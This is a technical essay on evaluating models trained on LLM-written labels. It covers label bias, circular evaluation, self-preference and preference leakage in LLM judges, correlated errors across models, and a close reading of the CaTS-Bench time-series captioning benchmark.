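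Llama 3.1 8B often made this kind of mistake. All its claims referred only to things in the tables, but just 48.7% were true. The two GPT-OSS models, which are larger and trained to reason before answering, were right at least 90% of the time. Each model also wrote the code that checked its own claims, so faulty code may have marked some of Llama's true claims as false. Human annotators agreed with 97.5% of the verdicts from the larger GPT-OSS model's code. Even 90% accuracy is low for a reference text. If each label contained five claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, 41% of labels (1 − 0.9⁵) would include at least one false claim.

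Error counts are unreliable. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, had crowdworkers and language models mark errors in model-written texts, including weather forecasts, and then checked a sample of the marks. They judged 45.3% of the crowdworkers' marks and 49.5% of the models' marks fully correct, though the models' sample also included a propaganda-detection task. Many of the other marks pointed to a real problem but put it in the wrong category. Some were wrong, as when models flagged harmless rounding or claimed that wind readings were missing when they were there. This suggests that published error rates include some false positives, although annotators must also miss some errors.

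These counts leave out most omissions, because annotators mark words that appear in the label. A label that doesn't mention the low at dawn can have an error count of zero.

### Random error and label bias

An error rate does not settle how much harm the errors do. Ten labels that are each wrong in a different way affect a student differently from ten labels that are all wrong in the same way. Suppose a label gives a number ℓ where the true value is t:

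ℓ = t + b + e.

Here b is an error that recurs in every label, and e is a random error that averages to zero. Label bias is b, or the equivalent habit in the labels' wording or choice of facts.

A labeller that rounds temperatures to the nearest degree, turning 14.8 °C into 15 °C and 10.4 °C into 10 °C, errs in both directions, and over many days the errors nearly cancel. A labeller that cuts off the decimal writes 14 °C and 10 °C. For temperatures above zero, its labels are never too high and are too low by about 0.45 °C on average.

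A student trained to minimise squared error learns the average label for each kind of input. With enough examples, e disappears from that average, but b remains however many labels are added from the same source. A student trained on the second labeller's output therefore learns to report temperatures about half a degree too low.

In a test, a student that answers s has an expected squared error of

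E[(s − ℓ)²] = E[(s − t − b)²] + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of e, and e is unrelated to the student's own errors. Random error adds the same σ² to every student's result, which makes all of them look worse than they are. Bias moves the target, so that the best possible score goes to a student with the same bias, at the expense of one that reports the true temperature.

Much the same holds for words. If a labeller misstates the day's rain in one label out of ten, with a different wrong figure each time, the correct figure remains by far the most probable. A student that always writes its most probable text will mostly ignore the mistakes, but one that samples from its probabilities will repeat some of them. If the labeller calls every wind below 10 m/s "light", the biased word becomes the most probable one, so even a student that always writes its most probable text will repeat it.

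Errors can also look random over a year but be biased on the days that matter. If a labeller makes mistakes only when many readings change at once, those mistakes will cluster on stormy days, and a yearly average would hide this.

Song and colleagues provide some evidence that a student model's error rate can end up close to its labeller's. They trained the small Qwen3-1.7B on weather forecasts written by Qwen3-32B. The small model made 6.10 errors per forecast before training, and its best version made 2.68 afterwards, compared with the labeller's 2.53. Fine-tuning the labeller on human-written descriptions of other data reduced its errors to 1.86, and the best student trained on its labels made 2.01. For short descriptions of people, places and companies, one student made fewer errors than its labeller, 0.29 against 0.45. That would make sense if some of the labeller's errors were random,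 but the training also used simplified and altered copies of the records, which may account for part of the gain.

Even the best weather student model makes mistakes that a simple check would miss. In one forecast, it gave 7.46 °C as the temperature for 4 January, a number that is in the record but belongs to 18:00 on 3 January.

### Human forecasters disagree too

Human labels are often a fair standard for the numbers in model-written labels, but much less so for the words. The SumTime project at the University of Aberdeen found this when it collected 1,119 weather forecasts for offshore oil rigs. Five professional meteorologists had written them, mainly from numerical weather data that the project also collected.

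Reiter and Sripada, in *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases*, worked out what each forecaster meant by phrases such as "by evening". They took statements about wind and searched the data, which had one row every three hours, for the row with the stated speed and direction. The time of that row gave the meaning of the phrase. For "by evening" the results were:

| Forecaster | 18:00 | 21:00 | 00:00 | Other times | Total |
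|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 30 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 47 |
| F2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 22 |
| F3 | 2 | 8 | 80 | 1 | 91 |
| F4 | 27 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 34 |
| F5 | 13 | 11 | 14 | 4 | 42 |

(The paper gives F1's total as 37, but its grand total of 236 implies 47.) F4 usually used "by evening" to mean 18:00, F3 nearly always used it to mean midnight, and F5 had no settled meaning for it. If F3 and F4 each kept their usual meaning when writing about rain, "the rain had stopped by evening" would be true of the harbour day in F3's usage and false in F4's.

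For phrases with an obvious meaning, such as "by midnight", the matching method found the expected time in 86% of cases. The 14% error rate cannot explain the gap between F3 and F4. But the forecasters differed little in their use of "by midday", which meant 12:00 in 191 of 239 cases.

They also chose different verbs. When the wind dropped and the next word was "variable", F2 wrote "easing" all 19 times, while F3 wrote "falling" 61 times out of 64. Reiter and Sripada also had a program learn rules for choosing between "decreasing" and "easing". The rule for F3 depended on the size and duration of the drop, while the rule for F5 depended only on the date of the forecast, which suggests that F5's habits changed over time. The rules were only mildly successful, with an error rate of 25%, compared with 33% for always choosing the most common verb.

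The forecasters also went beyond the data. About 9% of their wind phrases (343 of 3,654) matched no row. One forecast had the wind turning north-east in the early afternoon, when the data had it between east and east-north-east. The forecaster may have made a slip, or may have had good reason to think the numerical prediction was too slow. Meteorologists also had satellite images and years of experience, so a claim beyond the data is less worrying from them than from a labeller with only the table.

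If five people wrote the harbour labels, the differences in how they used words would partly cancel out and act more like random error. A single language model applies its own habits to the whole dataset, so those habits become label bias. This is a disadvantage in a test, because a student that uses another reasonable meaning of "evening" loses marks whenever the two meanings differ.

Consistent wording also has advantages. Reiter, Sripada and colleagues (2005), in *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, built a forecast generator with fixed rules for turning data into words. It avoided words that only a few forecasters used and words that different forecasters understood differently. In an evaluation, forecast users preferred its texts to those of human forecasters, partly because of the word choice. So uniform wording need not be a defect, provided that the meanings are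 sensible and public. If a dataset's documentation states that "by evening" means 18:00, developers of a student model can adopt that meaning and users can judge whether it suits them. When a language model writes the labels, the exact meaning is usually unknown and may differ between versions of the model.

Sentence patterns can also become uniform. In the experiment with "all" and "most", Eida and colleagues found that the smaller GPT-OSS model was accurate but relied heavily on claims about "all" rows. The Llama models used a wider range of claims and were wrong more often. A labeller could make fewer errors while its labels became more alike, and an error count would not detect the loss of variety.

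### What computed statistics prevent

Many of these faults seem avoidable if code does the arithmetic first. For the harbour day, a prompt could include five computed facts, so that the labeller doesn't have to add up a column or find a maximum: 9.8 mm of rain, rain from 14:00 to 19:00, a high of 14.8 °C at 13:00, a low of 7.4 °C at 06:00, and a peak wind of 13 m/s at 15:00. If the code also converts timestamps and writes out every unit, the 17:11 sunrise and the 22 °F morning become much less likely. Kasner and Dušek added units to their records because they noticed that models otherwise guess them, which is risky for wind speeds. The labeller could still copy values incorrectly, but a program can find most of those errors.

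The labeller still selects what to mention. It may leave out the low at dawn even when given the figure, and it will probably mention whatever the code computed more often than other facts. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) uses a stricter prompt for short lists of facts, which requires the model to express every fact and infer nothing. Two sentences can't hold all 72 readings from the harbour table, but they could hold the five computed facts. Whoever wrote the list would then make the selection, openly and in the same way for every day.

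The statistics also don't determine the wording. They give the labeller the correct number, but it can still describe a peak of 13 m/s as "breezy", "blustery" or "strong" unless the prompt defines these words, as the Aberdeen generator's rules did.

Giving the model computed facts may even make its inferences worse. A note that the temperature fell 3.1 °C in two hours draws attention to the drop and can prompt the model to add an explanation, such as a cold front. The self-contradictory Manila report came from the version of AI-Meteorologist that received daily statistics computed by code, so correct arithmetic did not prevent a wrong interpretation.

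Code can add bias because it repeats a mistake in every label. On Kasner's course, some participants shortened their five-day forecasts by keeping one reading in eight, which left one per day. The readings were correct, but because of time zones they were for early morning in American cities, afternoon in Europe and late evening or night in Asia. Even accurate labels for these readings would have made America look colder than it was.

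## Circular evaluation: what it is and how it distorts scores

A labeller's habits, such as using "by evening" in its own particular sense, distort scores most when the same labeller wrote both the training labels and the reference texts, because student models then score higher for having learned those habits.

This is one form of circular evaluation. An evaluation is circular when its standard of correctness depends on the model being tested, its teacher, or a close relative of either. A relative is usually a model from the same developer or one trained on the other's output. Circularity can arise in four ways.

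| Route | Example in the harbour test | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller writes both the training labels and the test labels | The student trains on 800 of the labeller's summaries, and the test compares it with 200 more | Habits learned in training |
| The labeller or a relative competes in the test | A newer version of the labeller also describes the photographs | Habits that related models share |
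| The labeller or a relative is the judge | The labeller grades every student from 1 to 10 | Text that resembles the labeller's own |
| A model's own success decides which items stay in the test | Researchers drop the days that one competitor describes badly | That competitor's existing strengths |

A single test can be circular in several ways. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test descriptions for the wristband system MotionTeller, and it also competed in the test, where MotionTeller narrowly beat it. MotionTeller may have been better at interpreting the data, but it had also trained on thousands of descriptions in exactly the style that the test rewarded. In LLaVA's tests, GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and then graded the results. Human editing of the references should help, although people who start from a model's draft may keep some of its choices. CaTS-Bench measured how much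 scores change when people rewrite the captions.

The selection of test items can distort scores even when every label is correct. Suppose a model describes 60% of days correctly. If researchers keep only those days in the test, the model scores 100%, and if they keep only the days it got wrong, it scores 0%.

Circular evaluation is easy to confuse with data leakage, in which test items also appear in the training data. Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by copying 20% of a test set into the training data. This raised F1, a score that combines missed detections and false alarms, by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount copied. Testing on new days fixes leakage but not circularity, because the same labeller would describe the new days with the same tendencies.

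Random label noise is a different problem, since it lowers every student's score by a similar amount without favouring any of them. Distillation is a training method and does not by itself make a test circular. A distilled student can be tested fairly if the answers come from a rain gauge or from people who never saw the teacher's labels.

### How a better student can get a lower score

In a test made of true-or-false claims, such as "it rained before noon", the labeller marks each claim true or false. A student's score is the share of its answers that match the labeller's.

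Two yes/no answers agree when both are right or both are wrong. The probability that both are right is 1 − P(labeller wrong) − P(student wrong) + P(both wrong), where the last term puts back the cases that the subtraction removed twice. Adding the probability that both are wrong gives

agreement = 1 − P(labeller wrong) − P(student wrong) + 2 P(both wrong).

Suppose the labeller is right about 90% of claims. One student copies all its answers, including the errors. A rival student is right about 95% of claims, and its errors have nothing to do with the labeller's. For the copy, the formula gives 1 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 2(0.10) = 1. For the rival, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the claims, so its score is 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 + 2(0.005) = 0.86. These are the counts for 1,000 claims:

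| | Copy | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Student and labeller both right | 900 | 855 |
| Student right, labeller wrong | 0 | 95 |
| Student wrong, labeller right | 0 | 45 |
| Student and labeller both wrong | 100 | 5 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Score in the test | 100% | 86% |

The test ranks the less accurate student model first by 14 points. Its rival loses more marks for the 95 claims it gets right and the labeller gets wrong than for the 45 mistakes that the labeller doesn't share. The rival also gains marks for the five errors it shares with the labeller.

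A perfect student would score only 90% on this test, because it would disagree with the labeller on every mislabelled claim. To score above 90%, a student must share some of the labeller's errors. A student outscores a perfect one whenever more than half of its errors coincide with the labeller's (2 P(both wrong) > P(student wrong)).

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in real test results. They took 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a public leaderboard, and marked them against the answers of the best model from each developer in turn. Each answer key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This matters for anyone who keeps a set of labels for years, because new student models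 will eventually be better than the old labeller, and its labels may then understate their accuracy.

### When circularity does little harm

The formula also gives a bound on the distortion. A student's score differs from its true accuracy by 2 P(both wrong) − P(labeller wrong). Since the two can't both be wrong more often than the labeller is, the score can be too high or too low by at most the labeller's error rate. If the labeller is wrong about 1% of claims, no score is off by more than one point, and two students can swap ranks only if their true accuracies are within two points of each other.

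Unrelated errors are also fairly harmless. If the labeller is wrong with probability a and the student with probability b, independently, then

agreement = (1 − a) − b(1 − 2a).

As long as the labeller is right more than half the time, a student with fewer errors scores higher. With a = 0.1, students that are 95% and 90% right score 86% and 82%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, but the order is correct. The ranking can go wrong when some of the models being compared share the labeller's errors and others do not.

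The distortion is slightly smaller for questions with several wrong answers, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. If s is the share of joint errors where they give the same wrong answer, the last term of the formula becomes (1 + s) P(both wrong) instead of 2 P(both wrong).

None of this carries over neatly to wording. No answer key can settle whether a wind of 13 m/s is "blustery" or "strong", so the labeller's usual choice between them has no error rate. A student model that tends to choose the same word still scores higher, and making the labels more factually accurate will not change that.

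### Do judges favour their own text?

When the language model that wrote the labels also acts as the judge, its biases can affect the grades. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models favoured their own summaries of news articles, a bias known as self-preference. They found that the bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text.

A judge may prefer text from its own model family because that text is better, so measuring bias requires a comparison with judges from other families. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for four families of open models, which judged pairs of answers. No judge scored text that it had written itself. Counting a tie as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons with a Qwen judge and 54.4% with judges from the other families. Yi's answers won 49.7% with a Yi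 judge and 42.1% with the others. The related judge therefore added 7.6 points in both cases, although the win rates from related judges alone would suggest that Qwen was biased and Yi was neutral. All four families gained from a related judge, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

Another way to separate bias from quality is to include human scores. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and then grade all the answers. Three trained raters also scored each one. Leaving out some minor terms, their statistical model is

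judge's score = δ + β · (human score) + γ · (1 if the judge wrote the text) + λ · (1 if a relative wrote it).

Here δ is the judge's general leniency, β is how closely its scores follow the human ratings, and γ is its self-bias, the extra score it gives its own text when people consider that text no better than another. γ was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. GPT and Claude judges also favoured text from other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

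These effects were small, but they could still matter because the models' scores were so close. The average scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-bias. The estimates also depend on noisy human scores. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their average agreement was low after correcting for chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28). If the human scores miss a real difference in quality, that difference can appear in the estimates as bias.

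Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of the self-preference reported in earlier work is bad judging. They took cases in which a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a competitor's, and measured how often the judge voted for its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with an equally wrong one from a different model. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, the cause is its failure to spot the error, not a preference for its own answers. In repeats of four earlier studies, this failure accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B was 7.6 percentage points more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers than for its own. Some bias remained in other cases, including about half of the original effect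 for Gemma 2 9B on a set of general requests.

#### Results from newer models

Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older judge models. The largest recent study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), finds a strong effect. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight favored their own answers, including those whose answers ranked near the bottom. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

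Every judge ranks the same answer, so the answer's quality can't explain the gap between their rankings. But without a human ranking, the comparison doesn't show which judge was more accurate. A model may rank its own answer first because the answer fits the model's criteria for good medical advice, and those criteria could be right. In either case, a test that uses the model as its own judge gives it a higher score than other judges would.

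*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 90 texts, and one model from each company graded all of them from 0 to 10. After adjusting for each judge's severity and each writer's quality, Popov found that GPT-6.1 Sol gave texts from its own family 0.34 extra points and Gemini 4 Argon gave its own 0.55 extra, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family 0.28 points lower.

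Popov also changed the filename to name an author. On texts from its own family, a judge gave on average between 0.02 and 0.16 points more when the filename named that family than when it named a rival. On four documents Popov wrote, the average effect of a judge's own name in the filename ranged from −0.10 to +0.05. Scores on some individual documents changed by more than these averages, in both directions.

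*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference without using prose. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then graded the choices on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average grades. The advantage was only 0.003 points after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the choices and the severity of the judges, and left out two judges whose grades fell mostly on two neighbouring points of the scale. The models' choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model half the time, against 10% by chance. But telling a judge that a set was "your own selection" instead of another model's raised the grade by about 0.4 points, whether or not it was true.

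These results suggest that much of the blind effect comes from how a text is written. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. Text from the judge's own family was about twice as probable, per word or word fragment, as text from other families, and adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the finding that judges show no self-preference when there is no prose to recognise.

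The right remedy depends on the cause. If a judge gives higher scores to a familiar style, a judge from another model family may help. If it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, another judge of the same ability will make similar mistakes, so the test needs a better judge or a proper answer key.

### From labeller to student to judge

A judge model may favor a student model that was trained on labels written by the judge or a related model, even if the student itself is unrelated to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this effect. Despite its name, the effect does not require overlap between the training and test items.

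In one study, researchers gave 30,000 prompts to each of three large models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and trained one copy of a small model on each set of answers. The large models (the teachers) then judged head-to-head comparisons between the small models (the students). The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers in the comparison. If each student won 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, its average would be 50% and the score would be 20%.

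For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was 23.6% with Mistral 7B as the small model and 27.9% with Qwen 2.5 14B. For the students of GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%. A score can be zero because neither judge is biased, or because the two judges' preferences are too similar for the comparison to reveal a bias.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the labeller and the judge, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

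| Relationship | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The labeller is the judge | 23.6% |
| The labeller trained on the judge's output, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The labeller trained on the judge's output, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias hardly weakened when it passed through an extra generation of training. It fell a lot when the judge came from a different series in the same model family, but those judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0, were also weaker, so they may have been less sensitive to style.

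The judges mostly did no better than guessing when asked to pick out their own students' answers. A small classifier trained to tell the three groups of students apart did so with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers did contain detectable differences. In a separate run, having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style reduced the leakage between the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, while changing individual words reduced it less.

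Leakage depended heavily on the training method. The 23.6% comes from training a student to reproduce the labeller's text, which is how most of the systems in weather and sensor research work. When the labeller only chose the better of two answers that the student had written, leakage was 5.2%. When the student got four of the labeller's answers as examples in its prompt, with no training, leakage was −2.7%. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. In the harbour summaries, the rainfall total would therefore be less prone to leakage than the choice between "breezy" and "blustery".

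### Two attempts to keep model families apart

The usual remedy is to take the labeller, the judge and the competitors from different model families. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. They had language models write the questions for a test of long research reports, in which a report's score is the share of questions it answers. They ranked 59 report-writing systems using these questions and compared the result with a ranking based on human-written questions. Their main measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of systems, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

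τ was 0.734 with questions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.319 with questions by Llama 3.3 70B. Ten of the 59 systems had used Llama to draft questions about the topic before they wrote their reports, so the same model wrote both their preparatory questions and the test questions. These ten scored far higher on Llama's test than on the others. No such group stood out under Claude's questions.

Question quality probably explains part of the gap as well. Llama's questions were accurate but less closely tailored to what the user wanted to know. Both of these rankings also relied on a program to decide which questions a report had answered. When people both wrote the questions and checked the reports, the Claude and Llama versions matched the resulting ranking equally well, with a τ of 0.505 each. Claude's questions did better only on a version of τ that gives more weight to the top systems, at 0.383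 against 0.287.

Changing the model family did not make the test neutral either. Li and colleagues expect that the ten systems would have an unfair advantage on Claude's questions if they had used Claude to prepare, though they did not run that experiment. Using a separate family to write the questions prevents this advantage only when no competitor has prepared with that family.

Excluding the model that wrote the questions is not enough to prevent circular evaluation if other models help build the test. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes multiple-choice questions about heart recordings, share prices and weather data. Because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the question templates, the researchers excluded all Anthropic models from the evaluation. Code in each template calculates the correct answer from the data, which is a much better standard than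 a model's opinion.

GPT-4o, however, proposed concepts for the questions, checked the finished templates and helped decide which ones to keep. For each template, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini answered the same three questions, and the system discarded the template if the smaller model did better. GPT-4o was then one of the models tested.

Gwiazda and colleagues write that this filter does not affect the ranking of other models. But it can favour GPT-4o, because it removes templates on which that model was unlucky. If both models answered at random and were right half the time, GPT-4o would still have answered about 62% of the trial questions correctly on the templates that survive the filter, through selection alone. The final exam draws four or five questions from each template, and this advantage should mostly disappear on questions that were not in the trial. GPT-4o came fifth of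 six with 44.0%, and GPT-5 came first with 51.5%, so the filter evidently did not decide the winner. Still, a model outside the competition could have done the filtering.

They also replaced Claude with DeepSeek V3.2 as the question writer, and a panel of judges rated the two sets of questions about equally highly. This is useful evidence about the quality of the questions, but they would have had to give both sets to the same competitors to find out whether the writer affects the ranking.

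### Different families still share errors

Using models from separate families protects a test only if their errors are independent. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On HELM, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the official answer key, since two models that both give the true answer to a miskeyed question appear to share an error.

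Models from the same developer gave the same wrong answer more often, by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on the other leaderboard. Accuracy mattered at least as much. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, more than twice the increase for a shared developer. So the best available labeller and student may share many errors even if they come from rival companies. Comparing company names can also miss close relationships. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

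Language models used as judges seem to favour models that answer as they do. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges gave higher scores to competitors whose answers to other questions were more like their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A judge from a different company than the competitors may therefore still favour one of them.

Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper contrasts this with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because any sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The human figures also come from earlier studies of other questions, and people's forecasts may contain more random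 error, which lowers the correlation.

Shared errors also limit the benefit of using a panel of labellers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which model was right. A panel is better at cancelling habits that only one member has, such as a preference for its own style.

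It is better to measure the overlap than to infer it from company names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a simple ratio:

shared failure = P(both wrong with the same answer) / P(at least one wrong).

In the example with 1,000 claims, the ratio is 100/100, or 1, for the copy and the labeller, and 5/145, or about 0.03, for the rival and the labeller. The paper compares each ratio with an expected value, which it estimates from how often the other models in the study give the same wrong answer. The comparison matters because some questions have a wrong answer that almost any model would tend to give.

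The measurement needs items with known answers. For the harbour records, code can compute rainfall totals, peak winds and dry hours, so researchers could compare candidate labellers with the students they plan to test before anyone writes a reference text. They would still have to check wording and choice of facts separately, because a student can share the labeller's habits there without making any errors.

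## CaTS-Bench: the same models scored against model-written and human-rewritten captions

*CaTS-Bench*, a benchmark for describing time series in words, scores the same outputs from 20 systems twice, once against captions written by a language model and once against captions that people have edited. Comparing the two scores is one way to measure how much shared habits of wording affect a test. The benchmark comes from Sapienza University of Rome, the University of California San Diego and ItalAI Labs.

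### Two captions for each series

CaTS-Bench uses data from 11 public sources, which cover air quality in Indian cities, US border crossings, crime in Los Angeles, population statistics, road injuries in California, COVID-19, carbon dioxide emissions, diet, Walmart sales, a British online shop and farm productivity. Code cut random windows from each series, taking training windows from the first 80% and test windows from the last 20%. The air-quality source is most similar to the harbour table, because it has hourly readings that include temperature and sunlight.

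The labeller, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received a prompt containing the numbers, the place and dates, a line chart, and the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of both the window and the whole history of the series. The prompt limited the caption to four sentences and to the information supplied, but it also called for a comparison with "global or regional norms", which the sample prompt does not contain. One caption, about COVID-19 in Luxembourg, describes case numbers as "known to fluctuate unpredictably", which is not in the record.

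The accuracy of Gemini's captions seems to depend heavily on the computed statistics and other context it is given. With this information, 49 of 50 captions were factually correct, compared with only 5 of 50 without it. The experiment removed the statistics together with details such as units, so it does not show which mattered more.

Gemini wrote about 16,000 captions for training and 4,005 for testing. Of the test series, 1,746 also have a human-rewritten caption. Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, Gemma 27B and a large Llama model drafted these captions, then two members of the team removed speculation, varied the phrasing and added relevant numbers. They changed about 60 words per 100 on average, but this ranged by source from 13 for road injuries to 94 for border crossings. Air quality, the only source with hourly weather readings, has no human-rewritten captions.

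An earlier version of *CaTS-Bench* took most of its references straight from Gemini and called them "a sufficient proxy for human-written descriptions". The published version uses the human-rewritten captions as its main test.

The tested models received the same numbers, chart and historical statistics as Gemini, but not the statistics for the window itself. Their situation is close to that of the student with the 24 rows. Removing the chart made little difference to most models' scores, so the benchmark provides little evidence about a student that has only images. The team fine-tuned six of the 20 systems on Gemini's captions, and Gemini itself is also one of the systems tested.

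### Three checks on the labeller's captions

The team first checked facts in the captions by hand, searching for words such as "average", "peak" and "increasing" and comparing each claim with the data. The paper reports that over 98.6% of about 2,900 captions were correct, but its detailed results list 2,879 claims, not captions. At that rate, if each caption made five independent claims, about 93% of captions would be free of errors.

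About 62% of the checked claims concerned a mean, standard deviation, minimum or maximum, which Gemini could copy from its prompt. The check therefore tested copying more than reading the series. It also had no categories for dates, causes or omissions, so the Luxembourg caption could pass despite its unsupported explanation.

In the second check, 35 people each read 11 captions, about half written by Gemini and half by humans, and judged which were which. They were right 41.1% of the time, while guessing would average 50%. The team calls the result essentially random, but it is surprisingly low for 385 answers. If the answers were independent, guessing would produce a result this far from 50% less than once in a thousand experiments. The answers may not be independent, because one misleading caption could have fooled many participants. But if the result is real, people noticed a difference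 between the two kinds of caption and misjudged which kind was human.

The paper describes the human captions in this test as "written by humans" in one place and as human-rewritten in another. If they started as model drafts, people had fewer differences to detect. Either way, a student model may learn patterns that readers do not notice, as in the experiments on preference leakage.

The third check measured diversity. The team used several embedding models to compare all pairs of the 4,005 synthetic captions, about 8 million pairs. On average, 2.3% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95, the team's threshold for near-duplicates, compared with 0.15% of pairs among the human-rewritten captions. The larger synthetic set includes the air-quality captions and may contain more windows from the same series, which could explain part of this gap. Average similarity was almost the same, at 0.439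 for synthetic captions and 0.434 for human-rewritten ones.

Phrases also seem to recur more often in Gemini's captions. The number of distinct five-word sequences was 60.5% of the total, compared with 83.4% in the human-rewritten set. However, this percentage naturally falls as a collection grows, and Gemini's set has more than twice as many captions.

None of these measures rules out the possibility that the captions keep reporting the same kinds of facts. Of Gemini's 4,005 captions, 3,930 mention some kind of average, which the prompt had supplied. CaTS-Bench counts this as good coverage of statistical terms, but a model trained on the captions can also learn it as a habit.

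### What fine-tuning changed

Idefics 2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had the largest gains. This table gives its scores before and after the team fine-tuned it on Gemini's captions. The last column divides the gain on human-rewritten references by the gain on synthetic ones.

| Score | Human-rewritten references | Synthetic references | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.035 → 0.131 (+0.096) | 0.062 → 0.278 (+0.216) | 44% |
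| ROUGE-L | 0.213 → 0.325 (+0.112) | 0.255 → 0.442 (+0.187) | 60% |
| DeBERTa score, a form of BERTScore | 0.615 → 0.713 (+0.098) | 0.633 → 0.752 (+0.119) | 82% |
| Numeric fidelity | 0.514 → 0.748 (+0.234) | 0.528 → 0.791 (+0.263) | 89% |
| SimCSE, one embedding per text | 0.760 → 0.885 (+0.125) | 0.787 → 0.914 (+0.127) | 98% |

Numeric fidelity, one of two scores designed for CaTS-Bench, checks whether the numbers in the reference text, apart from dates, have matches in the model's caption. It gives a weight of 0.3 to the accuracy of the matched numbers and 0.7 to the share of reference numbers that the caption includes. A model that picks other correct numbers can therefore score lower.

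The paper does not compare the gains in this way. BLEU and ROUGE-L, the scores that depend most on exact wording, have the lowest ratios, as one would expect if Idefics 2 had partly learned to write like Gemini.

Idefics 2 also stated statistics more accurately. The team's other score compares stated statistics with the data and accepts an error of up to 5%. On this measure, the model's accuracy rose from 46.0% to 85.9% for the mean, from 68.9% to 97.2% for the maximum and from 63.9% to 93.7% for the minimum. These figures are almost identical in the human-rewritten and synthetic columns because the score does not use the reference text.

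Fine-tuning also changed which facts the captions included. The team used GPT-4o to annotate about 1,300 captions, and it found an average or similar statistic in 14.0% of Idefics 2's captions before fine-tuning and 95.5% afterwards, which is close to Gemini's own rate. But the test prompt asks for the mean, so the model may have learned to follow the instruction, to imitate Gemini's captions, or both.

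### How much of the gap is imitation?

All 20 systems have a higher BLEU score on the synthetic references, including those that never trained on them. Part of Idefics 2's larger gain on synthetic references therefore arises because they are easier for every system to match. Its BLEU score on human-rewritten references grew by a factor of about 3.7. The same growth on synthetic references would have taken it from 0.062 to 0.232, but it reached 0.278. By this rough estimate, easier matching explains 0.074 of the 0.120 difference between the two gains, and the other 0.046 probably comes from imitating Gemini.

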